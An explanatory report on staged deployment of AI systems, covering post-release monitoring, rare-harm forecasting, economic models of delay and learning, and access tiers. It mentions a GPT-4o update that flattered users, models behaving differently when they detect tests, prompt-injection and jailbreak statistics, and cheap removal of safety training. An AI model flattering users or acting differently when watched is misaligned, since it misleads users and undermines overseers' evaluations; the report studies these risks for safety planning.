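# Staged deployment of AI systems when safety depends on monitoring after release

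## What staged deployment is, and why some safety evidence comes only after release

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to a small group of people first and widening access in steps, each of which depends on what the developer has observed so far. It is also called staged release, gradual release or phased rollout. Software engineers use a similar method called canary release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users and automatic triggers restore the old version if errors jump. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), recommends canary release for agents too, with triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern in the tools that the agent calls.

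*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) says that gradual release gives the developer more time to find problems and limits the damage from those that appear while few people have access. Both benefits depend on the system running on servers the developer controls, so that the developer can change it or shut it down for everyone.

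### An invented example and some terms

Suppose an assistant operates a computer for its user, opening web pages, filling in forms, sending email and tidying files. Its developer intends it for 10 million people, who will each use it for ten sessions a week, and releases it in four steps.

| Stage | People | Sessions a week | Expected harms a week, if one session in a million causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
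| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| 4 | 10 million | 100 million | 100 |

A *stage* is a period in which a fixed group of users has a fixed kind of access. A change to either starts a new stage. For example, a new stage starts if the assistant could only draft emails for a thousand people and can now send them for the same people. A *gate* is the decision between two stages to expand, hold or withdraw access. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted here in sessions, and the *harm rate* is the probability that one session causes the harm in question. The last column of the table is exposure multiplied by a harm rate of one in a million.

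*Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and reviewing evidence of how the released system behaves and how people use it. A *safeguard* is a protective measure around the model, such as a filter on requests or a rule that the assistant must ask before it spends money. *Feedback delay* is the time from the first harm that monitoring eventually detects until the developer has fixed the cause or withdrawn access. *Reversibility* is the degree to which withdrawing or changing the system stops or undoes the harm. For example, someone can move a misplaced folder back, but shutting down the assistant won't retrieve a medical record it has emailed to a stranger.

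### One full cycle

Suppose the assistant's first 1,000 users have had it for two weeks. The developer monitors it through complaints, automatic flags on risky actions, and a sample of sessions that staff read with the users' consent. Three users complain that when they asked the assistant to clean up their mailboxes, it deleted unread messages from their bank.

The three complaints come from 20,000 sessions, and the same rate at full release would mean about 15,000 such losses a week. That projection is rough, since three cases are very few and some users will not have noticed a loss, but it is enough to justify a change. The developer changes a safeguard so that deleted mail goes to a recoverable folder and any large deletion needs the user's confirmation. The same 1,000 people then use the changed version for a while, because the fix may have faults of its own. For example, people may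 click through every confirmation without reading it. After this trial, the developer reaches the gate and decides whether to expand. If the losses have stopped and no new problems have appeared, it expands to 50,000 people. If the evidence is unclear, it stays at 1,000. If the losses continue, it withdraws the mail function or the whole assistant.

A real cycle from April 2025 went less smoothly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. After two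 days of monitoring, OpenAI saw on Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began a *rollback*, replacing the released version with an earlier one, which took about 24 hours.

The whole repair was fast, taking roughly five days from the start of the rollout, but the small first stage had missed the problem. The update passed that stage because the signals were thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and flattery does well on all three. More users or more weeks of the same ratings would probably not have helped. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, which is a reason against letting minor updates skip staged deployment.

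### Tuning a safeguard and measuring a harm rate

A developer may need live use for two quite different purposes, and the right schedule depends on which one is at stake.

One purpose of a trial is to tune a safeguard. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and suspect. A strict classifier produces many *false positives*, harmless requests that it flags as harmful, and a lax one lets harmful requests through. The right level of strictness depends on what people actually send, which the developer can only guess at beforehand. For example, a landlord who has the assistant send forty near-identical emails about a rent increase looks a lot like a spammer. The developer needs examples of such mistakes from the trial, and a modest number of well-chosen users can supply them.

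The other purpose is to measure the harm rate, because the decision to expand depends on that rate. Examples of harm alone do not show whether the assistant causes harm in fewer than one session in a million. The developer also needs a count of detected harms, a count of sessions, and a rough estimate of *monitor recall*, the share of real harms that monitoring detects.

Very low rates are hard to measure, even for a company with enormous traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* treats measuring such rare events as a problem in its own right. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, quotes the company's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users she gives for ChatGPT. At the same rate, the expected number would be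 0.7 among the assistant's first 1,000 users and 35 among 50,000. The rate of harm would be lower still, because it also depends on how often the model responds badly in these situations.

The two purposes, improving safeguards and estimating the harm rate, can conflict. Every change to a safeguard also changes the harm rate, so sessions from before the change are weaker evidence about the current system. A developer who adjusts a filter every week may end up with an excellent filter but no usable estimate of the harm rate.

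### Why tests before release leave gaps

Developers test models heavily before release, but more testing may not replace monitoring afterwards, because test results can differ from behaviour in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, calls this difference an "evaluation gap". It cites a study in which researchers further trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also increasingly distinguish some tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

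Some of the gap is a matter of sheer numbers. If session *i* has probability *pᵢ* of causing harm, and sessions do not affect one another, the chance of at least one harm in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every *p* is one in a million, this comes to about 1 percent for a week of the assistant's first stage and more than 99.99 percent for a week of its third. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still produce dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests.

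They also offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability that a query draws out a harmful answer, rather than checking whether a single answer is harmful. This probability is often small but above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and find that the highest score among *n* queries rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They can therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger deployment. The experiments used queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly tracked a proxy, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When the method extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

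This helps developers who want to learn about rare failures before their users encounter them. But the forecast holds only if test queries come from the same distribution as live ones and each query can be treated separately. Attackers, new uses and large groups of users all violate these conditions.

Attackers try to get around a model's safeguards on purpose. They learn from failed attempts and change the next one, while a written list of test attacks stays the same. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a crowd-sourced study of prompt injection (inputs built to get around a model's safeguards) collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Success rates had been falling slightly, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure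 From US*, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the company believed the reason was a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Staging a release does not guarantee that such attacks will show up early, because if the first 1,000 users are friendly volunteers, it is possible that none of them will attack the model.

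New uses can create safety problems even when no user is hostile. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. No test set covers a use that its makers have not thought of. Concerns about the model continued after the April rollback. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that linked GPT-4o to several cases of serious harm after very long conversations, though these links do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI has since retired the model. Harm that builds up over long conversations is hard to see in two days of aggregate feedback.

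Some effects exist only when many people use the same system. If the assistant always tries the same booking site first when asked to find a doctor's appointment, 1,000 users will do no harm, but 10 million may bring the site down for everybody, including patients who don't use the assistant. A reviewer who reads the sessions one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Monitoring 1,000 people for fifty weeks is about as good for finding ordinary rare failures as monitoring 50,000 people for one week, because both provide the same number of sessions. But more time with 1,000 people can't replace a larger release when the harm rate itself depends on the number of users.

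Crowd effects are less well documented than the other gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues mostly from structure, noting that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. A small example of this dependence came in June 2026, when Anthropic, under a government order, disabled its two most advanced models for all users at once, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports.

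### Staging for evidence and staging for other reasons

Companies also release products gradually because they are short of servers, or because a waiting list makes people curious. From outside, this can look the same as staging for safety, and the motives often mix. OpenAI, which had used the term "staged release" for GPT-2 in 2019, offered its successor GPT-3 in 2020 only through an online service. OpenAI (2024) says it did this because selling access would help pay for research, and because it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* adds that GPT-3 began as a private beta with a small number of users, and that the company studied pilots of new uses with a few customers before larger launches.

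Evidence from a staged rollout can still be useful when the developer has mixed motives, as long as some observation could have stopped the expansion. A developer that opens the assistant to 50,000 people when the new servers arrive, regardless of what the first 1,000 experienced, is staging the rollout for capacity. The rollout is staged for evidence if the developer has written down in advance which findings would make it hold and someone is looking for them, even if the servers arrive the same week.

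### Practice in late 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving their strongest models to limited groups first. In April, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) described how Anthropic kept Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, within a closed consortium called Project Glasswing, while OpenAI widened its own vetted programme to government bodies at every level. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 partners in June, at the US government's request, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates its public launch to July 9. Both companies now treat employees as an early group too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, requires a safety review before a model advances, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company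 held back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the public release of its newest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it while researchers worked on safeguards. Amodei left open a further delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

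## When waiting teaches something and when only use does

During a delay such as Anthropic's six weeks, people go without the system's benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer learns from it and whether the developer could still withdraw the system after release. A simple example with two periods of equal length shows how much both factors matter.

Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each period if everyone uses it. With probability 0.2 the system is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period of use. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first (the discount factor), because people usually prefer benefits sooner. Without further knowledge, a period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2.

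| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now, with no way back | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.72 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Release to everyone now, learn the truth from use, and withdraw the system if it is harmful | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.92 |

If the release is irreversible, waiting is almost twice as good as releasing now when waiting reveals the truth, but less than half as good when it reveals nothing. If the release is reversible and use reveals the truth, releasing now is the best choice in the table, because people get the first period's benefits and the developer can still withdraw the system.

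The argument for waiting before an irreversible step comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should consider the value of what people may learn by leaving the area alone for now. They called this value "quasi-option value". In the example it is 0.54, the difference in value between waiting that reveals the truth and waiting that reveals nothing. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

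The argument assumes that people learn more while they wait. *Learning by waiting* means learning about harm over time through tests and research, without wider use. *Learning by doing* means learning that happens only through real use, and faster with more use. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two in one model, since some side effects show up only after a technology has been in use for a while. Economists who write on AI disagree about delay mostly because they assume different kinds of learning.

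### Gans's model of learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) works out what follows if people can learn about a system's harms only by using it. His model has the same two periods and an imagined planner who weighs everyone's benefits and harms. The planner chooses the share of people who use the system in each period, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the system is harmful, damage d. Since d exceeds b, the planner would never knowingly keep a harmful system. The planner's initial probability that the system is harmful is μ, and the discount factor is δ. The example above has b = 1, d = 4, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9.

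If the system is harmful, the planner gets a signal of this after the first period with probability x₁. So a release to half of the people has a 50 percent chance of exposing a harmful system, and a release to everyone always exposes it. A signal is never a false alarm. If no signal comes, the planner lowers the probability of harm by Bayes' rule to

μ(1 − x₁) / (1 − μx₁).

For example, a quiet first period with half of the people lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.11.

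**Reversible release.** After a signal, the planner withdraws the system. After a quiet first period, the planner expands to everyone if the new probability is low enough for use to be worthwhile. The total value is

x₁(b − μd) + δ · max{0, b − μd + μx₁(d − b)}.

An optimistic planner is one who expects a net benefit from use even without learning anything, meaning that b is greater than μd. In the example this holds when μ is below 0.25. Such a planner releases to everyone at once, since each additional user adds both expected benefit and information. A pessimistic planner expects a loss in the first period but may accept it for the sake of what it teaches. Release to everyone is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when

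μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With the example's numbers, the limit on the probability of harm is 0.388. (The circulated draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61. That can't be right, because full release already loses 0.55 at a probability of 0.5.) So a planner who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of harm should still release to everyone, provided that withdrawal works and use reveals whether the system is harmful.

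**Irreversible release.** Now whoever gets the system in the first period keeps it, even if it proves harmful. The planner can only spare the people who don't have it yet. If the planner expands after a quiet first period, the total value is

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) · x₁(1 − x₁).

The last term is the gain from learning. A larger first stage is more likely to expose the harm, but it leaves fewer people to protect, so x₁(1 − x₁) is largest at one half. Setting the slope to zero gives the best first stage,

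x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

with full release if the formula gives more than 1. At μ = 0.2 the best first stage is about 69 percent of people and the plan is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for releasing to everyone at once. The draft starts from the correct total value but makes a slip in the derivation, and its formula would give 94 percent. When μ is below about 0.15, the planner should release to everyone despite the irreversibility.

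A pessimistic planner also needs to check whether the staged plan is better than never releasing the system, which is worth 0. The formula doesn't include this comparison. It only gives the best first stage for someone who will expand after a quiet period. At μ = 0.27, the formula gives a first stage of 45 percent, and the plan is worth 0.07. At μ = 0.30, it gives 38 percent, but the plan is worth −0.07, so the planner should release nothing. Releasing nothing becomes the better choice at about μ = 0.286. The draft puts this threshold at 0.329 because it checks only whether a quiet period would justify expansion, not whether the whole plan is worth more than 0.

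Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning". A laboratory finds the harm, if there is any, with probability λ, no matter how many people use the system. If release is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to delay, because the laboratory can keep working while people use the system. An optimistic planner therefore releases and a pessimistic one waits, just as each would in the first period without a laboratory. If release is irreversible, waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.54λ in the example, and immediate release is worth 0.38. Waiting is therefore better if the laboratory has more than a 37 percent chance of finding a harm that exists.

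Gans summarises the results by comparing each planner with one who has no way of learning:

| | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The corrections don't change the directions in this table, but they narrow the range in which a pessimist should go faster. "Faster" also means only that early use becomes more valuable. An optimist with a reversible system releases to everyone anyway. The published version, Gans (2025) in *Economic Policy*, also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

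The 37 percent figure depends heavily on the two periods being equal, so it is not a general standard for tests. A trial often lasts a few weeks, while the system may then stay in use for a year or more. Suppose the trial is one week and the later period counts for 50 weeks. Irreversible release now is worth 0.2 + 50 × 0.2 = 10.2, a week's wait that teaches nothing is worth 10, and a week's wait that reveals the truth is worth 40. Waiting is then better even if the tests have only a 1 percent chance of finding the harm. So when a mistake would be permanent, a short delay loses little compared with what it might reveal.

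### Why staging pays when early use is the most informative

In the reversible version of Gans's model, the planner releases to everyone or to nobody, never to a small first group. This is because Gans assumes that the chance of a signal rises in proportion to use. The last thousand users therefore add as much to that chance as the first thousand, so any trial worth running is worth extending to everyone.

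Real monitoring usually isn't like this. If a fault shows up once in every few thousand sessions, a small trial will probably find it and the next million users will mostly find it again. A simple extension of the model captures this by changing the chance of a signal from x to

1 − exp(−kx).

If harms occur independently, k is roughly the number of harms that monitoring would detect in one period at full release. Suppose a harmful version of the computer-using assistant causes harm in one session in a million, and monitor recall is 20 percent. At full release, it would cause 100 harms a week and monitoring would detect 20 of them, so k is 20 for a period of one week.

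Take a pessimistic planner with μ = 0.35 and a reversible release. The best first stage is

x₁ = (1/k) · ln[δμk(d − b) / (μd − b)],

which comes to 19 percent of users. A harmful system would then give itself away with a probability of about 98 percent, and after a quiet week the probability of harm would fall from 35 percent to about 1 percent. The plan is worth 0.49, compared with 0.19 for releasing to everyone at once, because it obtains nearly the same information with a fifth of the damage.

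The table below gives the best first stage under both assumptions about signals, with the value of the plan in brackets.

| | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal proportional to use, reversible | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.19) |
| Signal proportional to use, irreversible | 69% (0.43) | none (0) |
| Early use most informative (k = 20), reversible | 100% (0.92) | 19% (0.49) |
| Early use most informative (k = 20), irreversible | 17% (0.65) | 13% (0.35) |

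An optimist with a fully reversible release has no reason to stage it, even when early use is the most informative. Staging becomes useful when the planner is pessimistic or the release is hard to reverse. Most real releases are partly reversible and fall between the table's rows. The kind of signal matters most for a pessimist facing an irreversible release. If signals are proportional to use, no trial is worthwhile, but if a small group can reveal the harm, a trial with 13 percent of users is worthwhile.

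For the assistant, a first stage of 19 percent would still be 1.9 million people, far more than the 1,000 it actually started with. A small first stage makes sense for harms that are easier to notice. If the total damage stays the same but a harmful version causes harm in one session in 10,000, k is 2,000 and the best first stage is about 42,000 people. If it causes harm in one session in 200, the best first stage is about 1,200 people. So stages of 1,000 and 50,000 people suit fairly frequent faults.

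*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different curve. In its model, the chance of learning something from a trial with m users is (m/κ) raised to a power below 1, where κ is the number of users who would make learning certain. It is best to release the system to everyone if the expected harm is low, and to try it on a limited group first if the expected harm is high. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example.

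The exact curve matters for very dangerous systems. The curve used by Guerreiro and colleagues is infinitely steep at zero, so some trial is always worth running, however dangerous the system looks. With an exponential curve, a sufficiently pessimistic planner runs no trial. The exponential curve seems more sensible for a system that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe, because no trial group is small enough to be harmless.

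In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also recommends more small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice follows if the first users teach us more than later ones, but not from the reversible model with proportional signals.

### When time alone teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes and using it teaches them nothing more. In the model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The paper assumes that the damage grows with the technology's quality, since a more capable system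 can also do more harm.

As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more confident that none will. If the disaster, supposing there is to be one, arrives at a rate of r per year, the probability μ that it will happen changes by

dμ/dt = −rμ(1 − μ).

In the worked example, μ starts at 20 percent and r is 5 percent a year. By this formula, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on the current chance of a disaster, the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the harm if it can't.

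Adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. In the example, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points above. Faster growth slows adoption because the possible damage grows faster too, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

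These figures are little help in deciding how many weeks an AI system should spend in a trial. The two technologies start out equally good, so switching early gains almost nothing. Under the adoption formula, no sector switches for roughly the first 18 years in the slow-growth case, or the first 9 in the fast-growth case. This fits a technology that slowly transforms whole industries better than a system that people already want to use.

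Gradual adoption also has a different purpose here than in a staged rollout. Sectors switch in order of how much damage they could suffer, starting with those that have the least to lose, and nobody learns anything from watching the early ones. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion they accept that early adoption may help society to learn, which might justify trying the technology in a few sectors. But it may also increase the risks, which would be a reason not to try it.

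Both sides can be right about different harms. A laboratory can find out whether a model gives usable instructions for making a poison, but an assistant's effect on how a million people handle their money depends on what those people do with it. Delaying the release of a single system may therefore be sensible for one danger and pointless for another.

### Learning first or learning later

A developer that can learn by waiting still has to decide when to wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studies this decision for a company developing stronger models. The company can pause development and put more of its computing power into safety research. The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and a total hazard of H over some period means a probability of 1 − exp(−H) that this loss occurs.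 Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazards by the same proportion.

Suppose that after the pause the company continues on the path it would have followed anyway, only later. A short pause then reduces the total hazard if

mA > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running during the pause.

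The numerical example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals. It covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of total hazard. In the example, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. That figure is also the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce it, so the example is not evidence that pauses work this well.

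A pause becomes less valuable as development goes on, and after about 16 months it does more harm than good. By then, continuing to run the current model is itself dangerous, and little future hazard remains for a pause to reduce.

Roughly the same reasoning applies to widening access. Suppose the developer keeps the assistant at 50,000 people for four extra weeks, which pushes everything after that back by four weeks. At one harm in a million sessions, the delay adds 2 expected harms. If the developer uses the time to cut the harm rate by a tenth, it prevents about 10 harms in every week of full release. The same delay at 1 million people would add almost 40 expected harms for the same protection. This is a reason to do safety work early, as long as the developer can already see what needs fixing.

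The main reason to learn later is that some things can't be learned earlier. Research on a stronger model may be more productive, and lessons from a weak model may no longer apply to a strong one. Gan gives an exact condition for when the later of two equally long pauses is better. The later pause's extra protection from that point on must exceed the protection the company gives up in the meantime, plus any increase in the hazard of the pause itself.

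In the example, this condition is hard to meet. A 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety work is best at the very start if the knowledge it produces doesn't fade, whether the productivity of safety research stays constant or triples by the end. If half of the knowledge fades and productivity stays constant, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting at once is negligible. Waiting makes much difference only if productivity triples and half of the knowledge fades. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if it starts at once.

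Slowing down without learning anything usually makes things worse in this model, because the company spends more months running dangerous systems. One rule that limits the share of computing power used for research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. An early pause is an exception, because the company's supply of computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. In the example, a 12-month pause at the start in which the company learns nothing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result assumes that rapid progress doesn't make each step more dangerous, which many people who worry about a sudden jump in capabilities would reject.

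### What a delay can buy

Waiting is useful when something happens in the meantime that reduces expected harm. A developer that proposes to wait should be able to say which of the following it expects and who is working on it.

According to Gans, lab learning works when the thing being studied behaves the same way in real use. This is broadly true of drugs and building materials, which regulators check before people use them. It is less true when people change their behaviour in response to the system. For example, AI may weaken students' motivation by making assessment harder, but over time it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short study before release could find the first effect and miss the second, which could delay a system that does more good than harm. Conversely, a new social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once it is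 widely used.

Six weeks of testing could show whether a malicious web page can trick the assistant into emailing private files, but not whether people stop reading its confirmation requests after half a year. If the second question is the important one, the developer needs a small group of real users who have had the assistant for that long.

Waiting can also produce evidence when somebody else goes ahead. A hospital that postpones buying an AI system can learn from its use at other hospitals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from each other's choices, explains why this can cause too much delay. Whoever acts early provides information to everyone else but gets no reward for it, so everyone has a reason to let others go first. If all the hospitals wait, none of them learns anything, because the evidence has to come from a hospital that uses the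 system.

**Better safeguards.** A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the system is harmful, as long as the developer uses it to reduce the possible harm. In the opening example with an irreversible release, waiting one period is better than releasing immediately if better safeguards reduce the damage from 4 to below about 2.9. Halving the damage to 2 makes waiting worth 0.54, compared with 0.38 for immediate release.

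The case for waiting is much weaker when the release is reversible. Even if the delay removed all possible damage, waiting would be worth 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from releasing now and withdrawing the system if it proves harmful. This result again depends on the periods being equal. If a week of work removed the damage for the next 50 weeks, waiting would be worth 50 and immediate release 40.2.

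Better safeguards also reduce the need to learn, because there is less damage for the knowledge to prevent. Gans infers that investment in reducing harm would slow adoption when learning comes from use and release is reversible. This is true only of the part of adoption that aims at learning. A smaller d also reduces the harm done in the first period, and in the model this effect is larger, so on balance better safeguards favour earlier release.

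Waiting gives outsiders time to prepare protections that the developer doesn't control. Gans's examples include social security and education for people whose jobs change, tools against misinformation, and better cybersecurity. Some of these protections work only if people prepare them in advance. For example, AI may soon be able to forge historical documents and recordings that nobody can tell from real ones. A library could protect the record by giving authentic copies a date stamp that nobody can alter, but it has to do this before convincing forgeries are common, since a stamp made afterwards proves little.

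Outsiders can prepare in this way only if they know what is coming and have the means to act. If a developer holds a model back for three months without telling anyone what it can do, software companies won't know which flaws to repair and will be no better prepared when the three months end.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument for general readers, says that a pause is justified by what can be learned during it. That is slightly too narrow, because safeguards and preparation can also justify a pause. But a delay that brings no test results, no better safeguards and no preparation has only drawbacks. In the opening example, such a delay before an irreversible release reduces the value from 0.38 to 0.18.

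If a planner expects the system to do more harm than good, preventing that harm is a good reason to refuse the release. But if nothing changes while the planner waits, the same reason will apply in every later period. Calling the refusal a delay then hides the fact that the planner has decided against release, and it may keep anyone from doing the work that could make the system safe enough to release.

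## Choosing who gets access first, and to what

Gans describes a trial by one number, the share of people who use the system. A developer planning a real stage makes at least six choices: how many people to admit, how to vet them, which tools and permissions to give the system, which topics it should refuse, how much use to log, and whether to release the weights (the files that make up the trained model). Each choice affects which harms can show up during the stage.

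### What each choice reveals and hides

**Number of users.** A larger stage reveals more rare failures, but staff can read a smaller share of the sessions. If each user of the computer-using assistant runs ten sessions a week and the developer's staff can read 2,000, they can read a fifth of the sessions at 1,000 users and one in 5,000 at 1 million. A small stage is therefore better for catching subtle harms that only a human reader would notice, such as a polite email to the wrong client, provided they are common enough to occur among so few users.

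*Trusted access* means access limited to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. These users can test the system hard and write useful reports, and the developer knows whom to ask when something looks odd. But their use shows little about how careless or hostile people would use the system.

**Tools and permissions.** Monitoring an assistant that can only draft emails doesn't show what would happen if it could send them. Requiring users to confirm each action is a useful compromise, because each rejected proposal is evidence of a mistake that did no harm. But it doesn't show what the assistant would do unsupervised.

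If the assistant refuses all banking tasks, the developer learns how many people want them and how easily users get around the block, but not how well the assistant handles a bank account. Removing the block for vetted users lets the developer see what the assistant can do, but their use doesn't show whether the block works.

Detailed logs let staff reconstruct how a harm happened, even weeks later. But people who know that staff may read their sessions are less likely to ask about a divorce or a diagnosis. The developer may then see few problems with sensitive uses because people avoid them.

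*Open weights* are model files that anyone can copy, run and alter. They let outsiders run tests the developer never thought of, but the developer can't monitor the copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that test results for the original model don't carry over to altered versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

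### From a release scale to tiers of access

The standard scheme for comparing releases comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps.
3. Hosted: people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
4. Cloud or API access: outside programs can also send it requests, which allows more research.
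5. Downloadable: people can get the model itself, though perhaps not its training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available, including the data and code.

More open access lets outsiders study a system better but gives the developer less control over it. Solaiman treats vetting users as a separate choice from how open the release is. Vetting works better for hosted systems because the developer can revoke access, although people may still share passwords or screens. It is weaker for downloads, since one person can pass on the files. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion began with hosted access in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later.

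Staged release can move a system between levels on this scale or widen access within one, so it doesn't fit neatly at any single level. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. The assistant's four stages would all count as hosted access, although the last has 10,000 times as many users as the first.

Newer schemes base access more on what a system can do and who is using it. The large developers have since adopted frameworks in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger controls. Toh and Jain propose three tiers by purpose. Systems for learning would be open even to anonymous users, systems for research and development would require registration, and frontier systems would go only to vetted organisations, with full logs and no downloads. Regulators would consider each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared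 purpose, and place it in the highest tier that any of these calls for. A system whose safeguards haven't yet been shown to be adequate could go into a stricter tier until they have, so the tiers can also work as stages. This is still only a proposal, and it doesn't specify how much evidence would justify moving a system to another tier.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is much like the invented assistant. It reads web pages, clicks links, fills in forms and can act in accounts where the user is logged in. In August 2025 Anthropic opened a pilot for 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list, whom it called trusted users, and promised to widen access gradually as its safety measures improved. All 1,000 had the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin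 that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

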